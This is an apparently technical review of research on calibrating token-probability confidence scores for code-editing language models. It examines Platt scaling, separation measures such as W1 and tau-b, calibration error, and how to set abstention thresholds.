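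W1 and tau-b can both be high even when accuracy rises and then falls as the score increases. Suppose that half of the outputs are correct and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 for correct outputs, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 for incorrect ones. Then W1 is 0.20, AUROC is 0.81 and tau-b is 0.44, all of which look good. But accuracy peaks at 80% for scores near 0.87 and falls to 67% at a score of 1.00, because the scores of incorrect outputs are more spread out. A Platt curve with a positive slope would still give its highest probability to the outputs at 1.00.

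*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) also objects that the assumption behind Platt scaling fits poorly if scores can't go below 0 or above 1. Platt designed his method for support vector machines, whose scores have no such limits. Lin and colleagues apply it directly to scores between 0 and 1, which can miscalibrate scores that need no correction. If scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting curve has a slope of about 5.2 and turns 0 into 0.07 and 1.00 into 0.93.

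Fitting the curve to the log-odds of the score avoids this damage, since a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave the score unchanged. Beta calibration is more flexible because it uses σ(a · log s − b · log(1 − s) + c), which can bend differently near 0 and near 1. Berta and colleagues add a squared term to the log-odds, which gave better results than a straight line in their experiments. To choose between these methods, we need to plot accuracy against the score, because W1 and tau-b each summarize the whole range in one number.

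### One curve may not fit every kind of input

A single calibration curve maps a score of 0.8 to the same probability of correctness for every input. For example, a model might attempt 300 fixes for each of two kinds of bug, and get 60% of the first kind right but only 20% of the second. For both kinds, two thirds of the correct fixes and one quarter of the incorrect ones score 0.8, and the rest score 0.4.

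| Kind of bug | W1 | AUROC | Accuracy at a score of 0.8 | Accuracy at a score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60% correct) | 0.167 | 0.708 | 80% | 40% |
| Second (20% correct) | 0.167 | 0.708 | 40% | 10% |
| Both together | 0.167 | 0.708 | 64% | 23% |

A single curve would turn a score of 0.8 into a probability of 0.64, which is too low for the first kind of bug and far too high for the second. ECE over all 600 fixes would still be zero. Measuring separation for each kind of bug wouldn't reveal the problem either, because W1 and AUROC compare the correct fixes with the incorrect ones and don't depend on how many there are of each. Tau-b differs between the two kinds, at 0.41 and 0.35, but ties or weaker separation could also cause such a difference.

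Lin and colleagues address this with what they call local Platt scaling. They group similar outputs by score and by numerical representations of the input and output text, then fit a separate curve to each group. To find out whether a score needs local scaling, we have to compare accuracy on different kinds of input at the same score.

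## Did high values predict good calibration in practice?

Lin and colleagues expected Platt scaling to work best on the scores with the highest W1 and tau-b. This held in program repair, where both values were high and calibration worked, and in vulnerability repair, where both values were lower and there was less separation for calibration to preserve. It did not hold in code refinement, where the model edits code in response to a reviewer's comment. Both values were about as high as in program repair, but the calibrated probabilities were still far from the actual rates of correctness.

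### The experiment

The 14 open models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. They had to be open because the scores require the probability of every token. Each model wrote one revision per item, always choosing the most probable next token.

| Task | Test items | Items for fitting the calibration | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | 777 bugs | 1,917 | Exact match, edit progress |
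| Vulnerability repair | 1,041 security flaws | 1,615 | Edit progress, checks passed |
| Code refinement | 900 review comments | 1,917 | Exact match, edit progress |

The code in both repair tasks is JavaScript or TypeScript, and the prompt names the static analysis rule it breaks. Code refinement covers nine programming languages. Lin and colleagues did not calibrate against exact match in vulnerability repair, because most models got fewer than 10% of the fixes right by that standard.

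They compared five confidence scores. Two are sequence-level scores, which average over every token in the output: the average token probability and the normalised sequence likelihood. The other three concentrate on the tokens where the model was least certain. They are the minimum token probability and two averages:

- The lowest-K token probability is the mean of the K lowest, with K set for each output at the point where the sorted probabilities level off.
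- Attention-weighted uncertainty also averages K tokens, but it favours uncertain tokens that strongly influence the tokens after them.

The focus is on a few tokens because most of a revision is routine, so the model predicts most of it with near certainty. The token probabilities were indeed strongly skewed, with most near 1 and a few far below.

For every combination of model, task, score and label, Lin and colleagues fitted one Platt curve on the training items and applied it to the test items.

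### Results by task

The minimum token probability did best overall. The table gives the range of its results across the 14 models. W1 and tau-b were measured before calibration, and the other measures after it. Bin coverage is how many of the ten equal-width probability bins the calibrated score uses. The last column is the average Brier skill score, computed here from the published Brier scores and accuracies. It is the fraction by which the calibrated score reduces the Brier score compared with always predicting the model's overall accuracy.

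| Task and label | W1 | Tau-b | ECE | Brier score | Bin coverage | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | 0.13–0.26 | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.11–0.20 | 5–9 | 0.19 |
| Program repair, edit progress | 0.13–0.20 | 0.24–0.37 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.18–0.22 | 6–9 | 0.14 |
| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | 0.04–0.18 | 0.08–0.31 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.12–0.20 | 2–7 | 0.09 |
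| Vulnerability repair, checks passed | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.19–0.25 | 1–5 | 0.01 |
| Code refinement, exact match | 0.15–0.26 | 0.25–0.48 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.09–0.25 | 2–7 | 0.10 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | 0.12–0.23 | 0.22–0.39 | 0.09–0.26 | 0.16–0.27 | 4–7 | −0.02 |

The tau-b ranges for code refinement cover all three scores that concentrate on uncertain tokens. The skill averages for that task leave out DeepSeek-LLM-7B, because its Brier scores are too low to be consistent with its reported accuracy. The average for checks passed leaves out two models whose calibrated scores all fell into one bin.

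In the two repair tasks, skill falls as W1 and tau-b fall, which supports the claim that separation predicts how useful a calibrated score will be. ECE doesn't follow this pattern. It is as low for vulnerability repair under checks passed, where the calibrated score is almost useless, as for program repair. Lin and colleagues describe calibration as worse in vulnerability repair, but by ECE alone it was slightly better.

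The sequence-level scores did worse. Their W1 was tiny on every task, although their tau-b was often respectable.

| Task and label | W1 for most models | Tau-b | ECE | Brier score | Collapsed into one bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | 0.01–0.03 | 0.13–0.39 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.12–0.24 | 8 of 28 |
| Program repair, edit progress | 0.01–0.03 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.22–0.24 | 7 of 28 |
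| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | 0.00–0.02 | 0.04–0.27 | 0.02–0.11 | 0.13–0.21 | 13 of 28 |
| Vulnerability repair, checks passed | 0.00–0.02 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.23–0.25 | 19 of 28 |
| Code refinement, exact match | 0.01–0.03 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.20–0.34 | 15 of 28 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | 0.01–0.03 | 0.31–0.45 | 0.09–0.32 | 0.17–0.31 | 5 of 28 |

Each row covers two scores for 14 models, or 28 calibrations. In 67 of the 168 calibrations, every test output received nearly the same probability. This happened in only 2 of the 84 calibrations that used the minimum token probability.

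### Collapse into one bin

Platt scaling turns a score s into σ(ws + β). If the fitted slope w is so small that ws barely varies across outputs, every output gets nearly the same probability, close to the model's accuracy on the training items. The probabilities then all fall into a single bin, and ECE is close to zero if the model is about as accurate on the test items.

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had already described this problem, which they call "bucket collapse", in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines of code and repairing programs. Platt scaling reduced average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the calibrated scores had a skill of about zero, so they were no more useful than a constant. The paper therefore gives no ECE for any score with a skill below 0.05. For the remaining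 scores, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

Skill can also stay low when calibration improves. In *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024), Platt scaling improved calibration for every combination of model and programming language, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's skill stayed much lower than the other models'.

Lin and colleagues disregard ECE and the Brier score only when bin coverage is one. This rule misses many useless scores. In program repair, for example, the average token probability of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell into two bins after calibration and had an ECE of 0.02, one of the lowest in the study. Its Brier score under exact match was 0.22, the same as if it had always predicted the model's accuracy of 32.8%.

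Such a score may use one bin or two depending on where the bin boundaries are. Probabilities from 0.31 to 0.39 fall into one bin, but the equally wide range from 0.36 to 0.44 falls into two. A single unusual output can also add a bin. Requiring a minimum skill, as Spiess and colleagues do, is a better test because skill measures how much the calibrated score improves on a constant prediction.

### When W1 and tau-b disagree

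In program repair, the minimum token probability scored highest on both W1 and tau-b, so the results can't show which measure was the better predictor of calibration. In code refinement, the sequence-level scores had the highest tau-b, but the minimum token probability had by far the highest W1.

Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking to the task. A static analysis rule usually has few possible fixes, but a reviewer's comment may allow many. A low token probability may therefore mean only that the model split its probability among several correct edits.

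The minimum token probability was still expected to calibrate better, and it did. Its Brier score was lower than the normalised sequence likelihood's for every model where the two could be compared, except for one tie. W1 therefore correctly predicted which score was better for Platt scaling, even though the other scores ranked the outputs better.

This may reflect the fitting procedure more than the scores. Lin and colleagues fitted Platt scaling with L2 regularisation, which penalises large slopes and affects scores on a narrow scale most. They predicted that sequence-level scores would need "an unstable w that conflicts with standard regularisation".

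They don't give the strength of the penalty, but their description matches the default settings of *LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The default is an L2 penalty with a strength of 1. With this penalty, the fit minimizes the total log loss (the sum of −log of the probability given to each actual label) plus w²/2, as shown in the source code of diffprivlib, another Python library.

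For example, suppose that 40% of 1,900 training outputs are correct, and that the scores of correct and incorrect outputs are normally distributed with means 0.02 apart and a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group. Without a penalty, the slope is the difference in means divided by the variance, 0.02/0.03² = 22.2.

With the penalty, the best slope satisfies

n · (Cov(s, y) − Cov(s, q)) = w,

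where n is the number of training outputs and q is the calibrated probability. For small slopes, Cov(s, q) is about w · v · Var(s), where v is the average of q(1 − q). Hence

w ≈ n · Cov(s, y) / (1 + n · v · Var(s)).

In this example, Cov(s, y) is 0.4 · 0.6 · 0.02 = 0.0048, Var(s) is about 0.001 and v is about 0.24. The slope is therefore 9.12/1.45 = 6.3, less than a third of what it should be.

Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3. The outputs stay in the same order, but the required slope is only 2.22, and the penalty reduces it slightly, to 2.17.

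| Score | W1 | AUROC | Slope without penalty | Slope with penalty | Middle 90% of calibrated probabilities | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scale | 0.02 | 0.68 | 22.2 | 6.3 | 0.32–0.48 | 0.05 |
| Wide scale | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 0.17–0.66 | 0.10 |

The two scores contain the same information, but the penalty halves the narrow score's skill and puts most of its probabilities into two bins. Its ECE is about 0.08 because its highest probabilities are too low and its lowest are too high. The wide score's ECE is close to zero.

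An even narrower scale can make the calibrated probabilities collapse completely. If the gap is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.015 and 35% of the outputs are correct, the slope is 3.9 instead of 44. Nearly all calibrated probabilities fall between 0.30 and 0.40, although AUROC is still 0.68. **A score that collapses in calibration can therefore have had good separation beforehand.** Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect.

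The code refinement results suggest that something like this happened. Under exact match, the sequence-level scores had a tau-b of at least 0.32, which is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.73 or more if few scores are tied. Scores that rank outputs this well contain information a calibrator can use, yet the normalised sequence likelihood collapsed for 6 of the 14 models and the average token probability for 9. The relationship between score and correctness might have been weaker on the training items, but a penalty on a narrow scale is the simpler explanation.

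One could easily check this by fitting Platt scaling without a penalty, by dividing each score by its standard deviation first, or by using isotonic regression, which depends only on the order of the scores. Lin and colleagues tried isotonic regression, histogram binning and temperature scaling, but only on the minimum token probability, and only for two models per task. For that score, isotonic regression and histogram binning gave nearly the same results as Platt scaling, with Brier scores within 0.01. We'd expect this for a score that already has a wide scale, but it doesn't show how the sequence-level scores would have done.

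In program repair, the minimum token probability probably has a real advantage, because it also had the highest tau-b, which doesn't depend on the scale. In code refinement, W1 may have predicted the better score only because both W1 and the penalty favour wide scales.

### Why code refinement calibrated badly

Even the minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.14 or more in 23 of its 28 calibrations for code refinement. Under edit progress, at least four models had a clearly worse Brier score than a constant prediction of the model's accuracy would have given. CodeLlama-70B's score was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the constant prediction. These results are hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' summary that Platt scaling is "highly effective" with scores of this kind.

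Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers' comments cover anything from bugs to style, so the relationship between score and correctness may vary more between items than in the repair tasks. The training and test items also differ. When they plotted numerical representations of the inputs and outputs, the training and test items overlapped less for code refinement than for the other tasks.

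The published results point to a more specific problem, which is that the models seem to have been much less accurate on the training items. Consider the average token probability of CodeLlama-70B under edit progress. After Platt scaling, it had an ECE of 0.32 and a Brier score of 0.30, and 72.4% of the test outputs were correct. A constant prediction that was off by 0.32 would have a Brier score of

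0.724 · 0.276 + 0.32² = 0.30,

so the calibrated score behaved almost exactly like a constant. That constant can't have been 0.32 too high, because it would exceed 1. It must have been about 0.40. When the slope is close to zero, Platt scaling predicts the accuracy on the training items, so CodeLlama-70B apparently got only about 40% of them right.

Such a difference is plausible because the training and test items came from different sources. The test set was a benchmark that people had checked by hand. The training items came from a collection of 150,000 reviews with many errors, which Lin and colleagues filtered using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a check of 50 examples, the filter was right 88% of the time. If the reference revision in a training item doesn't address the reviewer's comment, even a good revision may be labeled 0. In the repair tasks, by contrast, the training and test items came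 from the same benchmark.

The results for temperature scaling fit this explanation. Temperature scaling has no β, so it is less able to reproduce the accuracy on the training items. In program repair under exact match, this made it much worse than Platt scaling. For CodeLlama-70B, its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.04 for Platt scaling. In code refinement, temperature scaling had the lower ECE in all four comparisons, including 0.09 against 0.21 for CodeLlama-70B under exact match.

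We can also estimate how much useful separation was left. If we shift the probabilities in each bin by the gap between the bin's mean probability and its accuracy, the Brier score falls by the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is at least ECE². Subtracting ECE² from the Brier score of the minimum token probability gives the following average skill.

| Task and label | Skill as published | Skill after removing at least ECE² |
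|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Program repair, edit progress | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Code refinement, exact match | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | −0.02 | 0.15 |

After the correction, code refinement is about level with program repair, as W1 and tau-b had suggested. This result requires the test labels, but it indicates that the confidence score was about as informative in both tasks, and that the calibration curve failed because it didn't carry over from the training items to the test items.

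Neither W1 nor tau-b could have revealed this, because Lin and colleagues computed both on the test outputs alone, and comparing correct with incorrect outputs in one dataset can't show how accurate the model is in another. The model's accuracy on the two sets would have shown that a problem was likely.

Spiess and colleagues found an even larger failure when they reused a calibration curve on another task. They fitted Platt scaling to line completion, where about a third of GPT-3.5's outputs were correct, and applied it to function writing, where about two thirds or more were correct. Average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they reused a curve between two sets of function-writing problems with similar accuracy, though that test used a different confidence score.

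### Separate curves for groups of similar outputs

To improve calibration on code refinement, Lin and colleagues used local Platt scaling, which fits a separate curve for each group of similar outputs. To form the groups, the method reduces the numerical representation of each input and output to 20 numbers, adds the confidence score and clusters the results. It then adjusts a new output's score using the curve of the nearest cluster. If the output doesn't belong to any cluster, the method either uses the global curve or keeps the original score.

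For the minimum token probability, the best settings produced only 3 to 13 clusters in the repair tasks and 3 to 7 in code refinement.

| Minimum token probability in code refinement | One curve | Separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| Average ECE, exact match | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average ECE, edit progress | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Average bin coverage, exact match | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Average bin coverage, edit progress | 5.7 | 7.4 |
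| Average skill, exact match | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Average skill, edit progress | −0.02 | 0.07 |

ECE and bin coverage improved considerably, but skill improved much less. Skill hardly changed under exact match, because spreading the probabilities over more bins helps only if the new differences match differences in accuracy. Both skill values are also well below the 0.22 and 0.15 they would reach without calibration error.

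Using separate curves made little difference in program repair. ECE for the minimum token probability fell by at most 0.05, and the Brier score by at most 0.02. In vulnerability repair under checks passed, none of the three scores that concentrate on uncertain tokens still collapsed, and coverage rose by up to six bins, but the Brier score again improved by at most 0.02.

Some of these gains may come from the way Lin and colleagues chose the settings. They tried 60 combinations of five minimum cluster sizes, six density settings and two options for outputs outside any cluster, and reported the one that did best on the test set. The best of 60 attempts will usually look better than a single curve even if clustering has no benefit. This matters most in the repair tasks, where the gains were small.

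For code refinement, they also tested how many labelled test items are needed to find good settings. About 20% to 40% of the test set, or 180 to 360 items, was enough. But someone with that many labels from the new distribution could instead refit the single curve, or only its β, to correct the average accuracy. They didn't compare against this simpler remedy, so we can't tell how much the clusters themselves contribute.

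The choice of settings suggests that part of the benefit came from avoiding the global curve. In all but four code refinement cases, the uncalibrated score worked best for outputs outside any cluster. In vulnerability repair, where the training and test items were more alike, the global curve always worked best for these outputs.

### Separation and skill in an earlier study

Spiess and colleagues provide a second test of whether separation predicts successful calibration. They didn't use W1 or tau-b, but they report each confidence score's AUROC, which also measures separation, and its skill after Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, so the training and test items came from the same source. Their results cover three models and five datasets, with six scores for each combination, including output length as a baseline. Excluding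 CodeGen2's program repair results, because it got almost none of those items right, leaves 78 of the 90 cases.

| AUROC | Cases | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or higher | 8 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| 0.61 to 0.69 | 21 | −0.03 to 0.12 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 46 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Below 0.40 | 3 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

Every score with an AUROC of at least 0.70 beat the constant prediction after calibration, and no score with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 beat it by more than 0.02. The most negative values come from a set of only 120 bugs, where the fit is unreliable. The 0.04 in the last row belongs to a score that tended to be higher on incorrect outputs (AUROC 0.34). Platt scaling can use such a score by fitting a negative slope, but with only 164 items the 0.04 could be due to chance.

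AUROC was a much poorer guide to ECE, as Spiess and colleagues note for GPT-3.5. On one set of function-writing problems, one of the model's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.73, with an ECE of 0.37 before Platt scaling and 0.11 after. On another set, the same score had a similar AUROC of 0.71, but its ECE after scaling was 0.06. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the repair tasks, where separation went with skill but not with low ECE.

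The study also partly tests whether a score's scale matters. It includes both the average token probability and the product of all the token probabilities, which varies far more between outputs. In line completion, the two had almost the same AUROC (0.66 to 0.68) and almost the same skill after calibration (0.07 to 0.09), so the wider scale gave no advantage. Spiess and colleagues fitted the curve to the logarithm of each score, but the average still had a much narrower scale than the product. We'd expect such similar results if the penalty was weak or absent, and they support the view that a narrow scale is not a defect in itself.

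The correctness label made a far bigger difference. For the same outputs, these two scores had a skill of 0.07 to 0.09 when a completed line counted as correct if the project's tests passed, and 0.30 to 0.43 when it had to match the original line exactly. A token probability is the model's estimate for a specific piece of text, so it predicts an exact match much better than working code.

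## When is a score good enough to set a threshold?

A simple way to use a confidence score is to choose a threshold, accept every output that scores at or above it, and withhold the rest. A withheld output might go to a person for checking, or the user might never see it. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

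A score is good enough if some threshold accepts enough outputs and lets through few enough errors. W1 and tau-b don't show whether such a threshold exists, because each combines many thresholds into one number, while a user usually needs only one threshold.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of outputs that a threshold accepts. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Their values for the ten outputs of the running example are as follows.

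| Threshold | Accepted | Correct among them | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold cannot increase coverage, but it can raise or lower precision. Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 removes only output 5, which is correct, so precision drops. Precision improves only if the removed outputs are less accurate, on average, than all the outputs accepted at the lower threshold.

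If a score is calibrated, precision never falls as the threshold rises. Precision equals the mean score of the accepted outputs, which is at least as high as the threshold, so accepting outputs that score 0.8 or more gives a precision of at least 80%. The running example's scores aren't calibrated, and only three of the four outputs that score 0.90 or more are correct, a precision of 75%.

Precision also depends on how often the model is right. Let A₁ be the share of correct outputs that a threshold accepts and A₀ the share of incorrect ones. Then

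precision = p · A₁ / (p · A₁ + (1 − p) · A₀).

A threshold of 0.55 accepts all of the correct outputs (A₁ = 1) and half of the incorrect ones (A₀ = 0.5), so precision is 0.75. If only 20% of outputs were correct and both shares stayed the same, precision would be 0.33. W1 and AUROC depend only on A₁ and A₀, so we can't work out the precision at any threshold from either one without also knowing p, the share of outputs that are correct.

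Thresholds can also apply to parts of an output. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) splits long answers into single claims, scores each claim and filters out the doubtful ones. It found this highly effective at making the answers more factual. Filtering is harder with code, because deleting one doubtful line often breaks the rest.

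### W1 and AUROC as averages over thresholds

The gap A₁ − A₀ shows how much more often a threshold accepts correct outputs than incorrect ones. As shown earlier, W1 is the average size of this gap when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

AUROC averages the same gap, but it keeps the sign and uses the scores of the incorrect outputs as the thresholds. In the calculation below, an output that scores exactly at the threshold counts as half accepted.

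| Threshold | A₁ (correct) | A₀ (incorrect) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.208 |
| 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The average gap is 0.271. It always equals AUROC minus ½, because the average share of correct outputs that score above a random incorrect one is AUROC by definition, and the average share of incorrect outputs that do so is ½. Drawing the thresholds from the correct outputs, or from all outputs, gives the same result.

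The two averages differ most when the scores lie close together. If nearly all outputs have an average token probability above 0.9, nine tenths of the thresholds in W1 accept almost everything and have a gap near zero. AUROC uses only thresholds where there are outputs to separate.

Another option is to report the largest gap instead of an average. The largest absolute gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the largest signed gap is the maximum of Youden's index, a measure used in medical statistics. Both are 0.5 in the running example, at any threshold above 0.50 and up to 0.60.

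None of these numbers determines how well a score performs at the threshold someone uses. The two calibrated scores discussed earlier, for a model that is right 60% of the time, are an example. The first gives 0.8 to half of the outputs and 0.4 to the rest, and the second gives 0 to one sixth of them and 0.72 to the rest.

| Measure | Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 | Scores of 0.72 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.708 |
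| Largest gap | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| W1 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.168 |
| Precision at 50% coverage | 80% | 72% |
| Precision at 83% coverage | 64% | 72% |

The second score is at least as good as the first by all four summary measures, and it is the better choice for someone who wants to accept most outputs. But no threshold on it gives a precision above 72%, so someone who needs 75% can use only the first.

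Such reversals are common. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets. A single classifier did best at every threshold on only one of those datasets.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that accepting a correct output gains b, accepting an incorrect one loses c, and withholding an output gains and loses nothing. If an output is correct with probability q, accepting it brings an average of q · b − (1 − q) · c. This is positive when

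**q > c/(b + c).**

If the loss c from a wrong fix is four times the gain b from a right one, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. If the loss and gain are equal, it is 0.5. If withholding a fix also causes a loss h, for example because a person must then write the fix, the threshold drops to (c − h)/(b + c).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) evaluates models with a version of this rule. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and abstaining scores zero, so the threshold is τ itself. The average score per question is then

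utility = coverage · (precision − τ).

A threshold that gives positive utility, meaning precision above τ, is not necessarily the best one. In the running example with τ = 0.7, a threshold of 0.55 has a utility of 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04, while a threshold of 0.75 has a utility of 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.05. Only two of the three outputs between these thresholds are correct (67%), which is below the required 70%, but accepting them still leaves overall precision at 75%. People who lower the threshold until precision just meets a target can therefore accept outputs that reduce utility.

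Hand points out that choosing the threshold with the largest gap is right if the cost of each kind of mistake is inversely proportional to the size of its group, which means c/b = p/(1 − p). The cost rule then gives a threshold of p. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this would withhold every output with less than a 90% chance of being correct, whatever an error costs. Hand considers such choices almost certainly inappropriate because people base them on convenience, not on how serious each mistake is.

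### The dispute over AUROC

Hand has a deeper objection to AUROC. Suppose people always pick the threshold that minimizes their loss, given how bad a false positive is for them relative to a false negative. If we don't know this ratio, we can average the loss over many ratios, but we should weight the ratios the same way for every confidence score we compare. AUROC is equivalent to such an average, except that its weights depend on the confidence score being evaluated.

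For example, if most values of a calibrated score are near 0.9, most of the weight goes to cases where an error does about nine times as much harm as a correct output does good. Another score on the same outputs might put most of the weight on cases where the harm and benefit are equal. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on their heights. He proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier and gives less weight to extreme ratios of harm to benefit.

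Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) answer in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* that this objection applies only if people choose the best threshold for their costs. They work out the expected loss for other ways of choosing a threshold and find that each has its own matching measure. The table assumes that all cost ratios are equally likely.

| How people choose the threshold | Measure that determines the expected loss |
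|---|---|
| At random on the score's scale | Mean absolute difference between score and label |
| By accepting a random share of the outputs | AUROC |
| By the cost rule, treating the score as a probability | Brier score |

W1 belongs with the first row. If correct and incorrect outputs count equally, the expected loss in that row is half of 1 minus the difference in mean scores. Under stochastic dominance this equals (1 − W1)/2, or 0.408 in the running example, so a higher W1 means a lower expected loss for someone who picks a threshold blindly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that picking blindly is arguably unrealistic, since people almost always know something about their costs, and suggest treating it as a worst case.

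They also show that which of two models is better can depend on how people set the threshold. In their example, a naive Bayes classifier has a better AUROC than a decision tree (0.791 versus 0.671) but a worse Brier score (0.328 versus 0.231).

| Way of setting the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Cost rule applied to the score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
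| Share of items in each class set from the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranks the items better than the decision tree does, but its scores are poor probabilities. Its loss is higher than the tree's when the threshold relies on the scores' values, but is the lowest in the table when only their order matters.

### When order is enough

The order of the scores is enough when the user fixes how many outputs to accept or review. If a team has time to check three of the ten outputs in the running example, it should check the three with the lowest scores, which include two of the four errors. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same three lowest. But a fixed budget doesn't guarantee any level of precision. If the model starts making more errors, the team still checks three outputs in ten, and more errors get through.

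One can also set a threshold on an uncalibrated score by trying different values on labelled outputs. The squeezed score is 1.00 for correct outputs and 0.98 for incorrect ones, so a threshold of 0.99 separates them perfectly. Applying the cost rule to this score would give a threshold of 0.8, which accepts all 100 outputs, including the 40 errors.

A score must be calibrated if the threshold has to change without new labels. This can happen because errors are more serious in some outputs than in others, as when a model edits both payment code and comments, or because their seriousness changes after the system is in use. People who use the scores to make their own decisions also need them to be calibrated.

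A strict threshold requires good calibration at the top of the scale, where ECE can be misleading. Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. If accuracy is 0.05 below the score, the error rate at a score of 0.55 is 50% instead of the expected 45%. At a score of 0.95, it is 10%, double the expected 5%.

They propose the calibrated size ratio, which adds up 1/(1 − s) over the incorrect outputs and divides by N. It should be close to 1 for a calibrated score, and confident errors raise it sharply. In the running example it is 1.7, and the error at 0.90 contributes more than half of that, although ten outputs are too few to rule out chance. They also prove that for any dataset with at least one error, scores can be chosen that keep the ECE below 1/N while making the ratio arbitrarily high.

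### Thresholds for code revisions

Lin and colleagues tested thresholds on the most accurate model for each task. They withheld revisions with calibrated scores below a threshold and measured the precision of the rest. If the scores are well calibrated, precision should be at least about as high as the threshold. The table compares the highest thresholds where this was true with the model's accuracy, which is the precision when every revision is accepted.

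| Task and label | Model | Precision with no threshold | Highest threshold, sequence-level scores | Highest threshold, scores that focus on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | CodeLlama-70B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Program repair, edit progress | CodeLlama-70B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.31 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.54–0.65 |
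| Vulnerability repair, checks passed | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Code refinement, exact match | CodeLlama-70B | 0.52 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.41–0.90 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | CodeLlama-70B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55–0.90 |

In the two repair tasks, the sequence-level scores never support a threshold more than about 0.06 above the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues note that, for program repair, a developer would do about as well without these scores by never abstaining and using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every revision. The scores that focus on uncertain tokens allow much stricter thresholds. In program repair under exact match, a developer could require about 73% precision from a model that is right 41% of the time.

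For code refinement, the threshold alone is a poor guide. A threshold of 0.42 means a precision of at least 42%, but accepting every revision already gives 72%, the model's accuracy. The lower ends of the ranges in the last column, 0.41 and 0.55, are also below that accuracy. Only the minimum token probability, which had the widest range and reached 0.90, clearly has a useful threshold.

Part of the advantage of the scores that focus on uncertain tokens may come from the calibration method, because they had separate calibration curves for groups of similar outputs, while the sequence-level scores had a single curve. The case study also measures precision but not coverage, the share of revisions that a threshold keeps. A threshold of 0.90 is much less valuable if it keeps only five revisions than if it keeps a third of them.

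In code refinement, the sequence-level scores had the highest tau-b, so they might have done better at selecting a fixed share of the revisions, such as the top fifth. That selection depends only on the order of the scores, which Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves even when it squeezes them into a narrow band. Comparing precision at equal coverage would show whether the minimum token probability selects better revisions or is only better calibrated.

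### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows this comparison at every coverage. Its vertical axis is selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The usual summary is the area under the curve, AURC, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_i,

where R_i is the share of errors among the i outputs with the highest scores, and i runs from 1 to N. In the running example, with ties broken at random, AURC is 0.236. A random order would give 0.400 on average, which is the model's error rate, and a perfect order would give 0.113.

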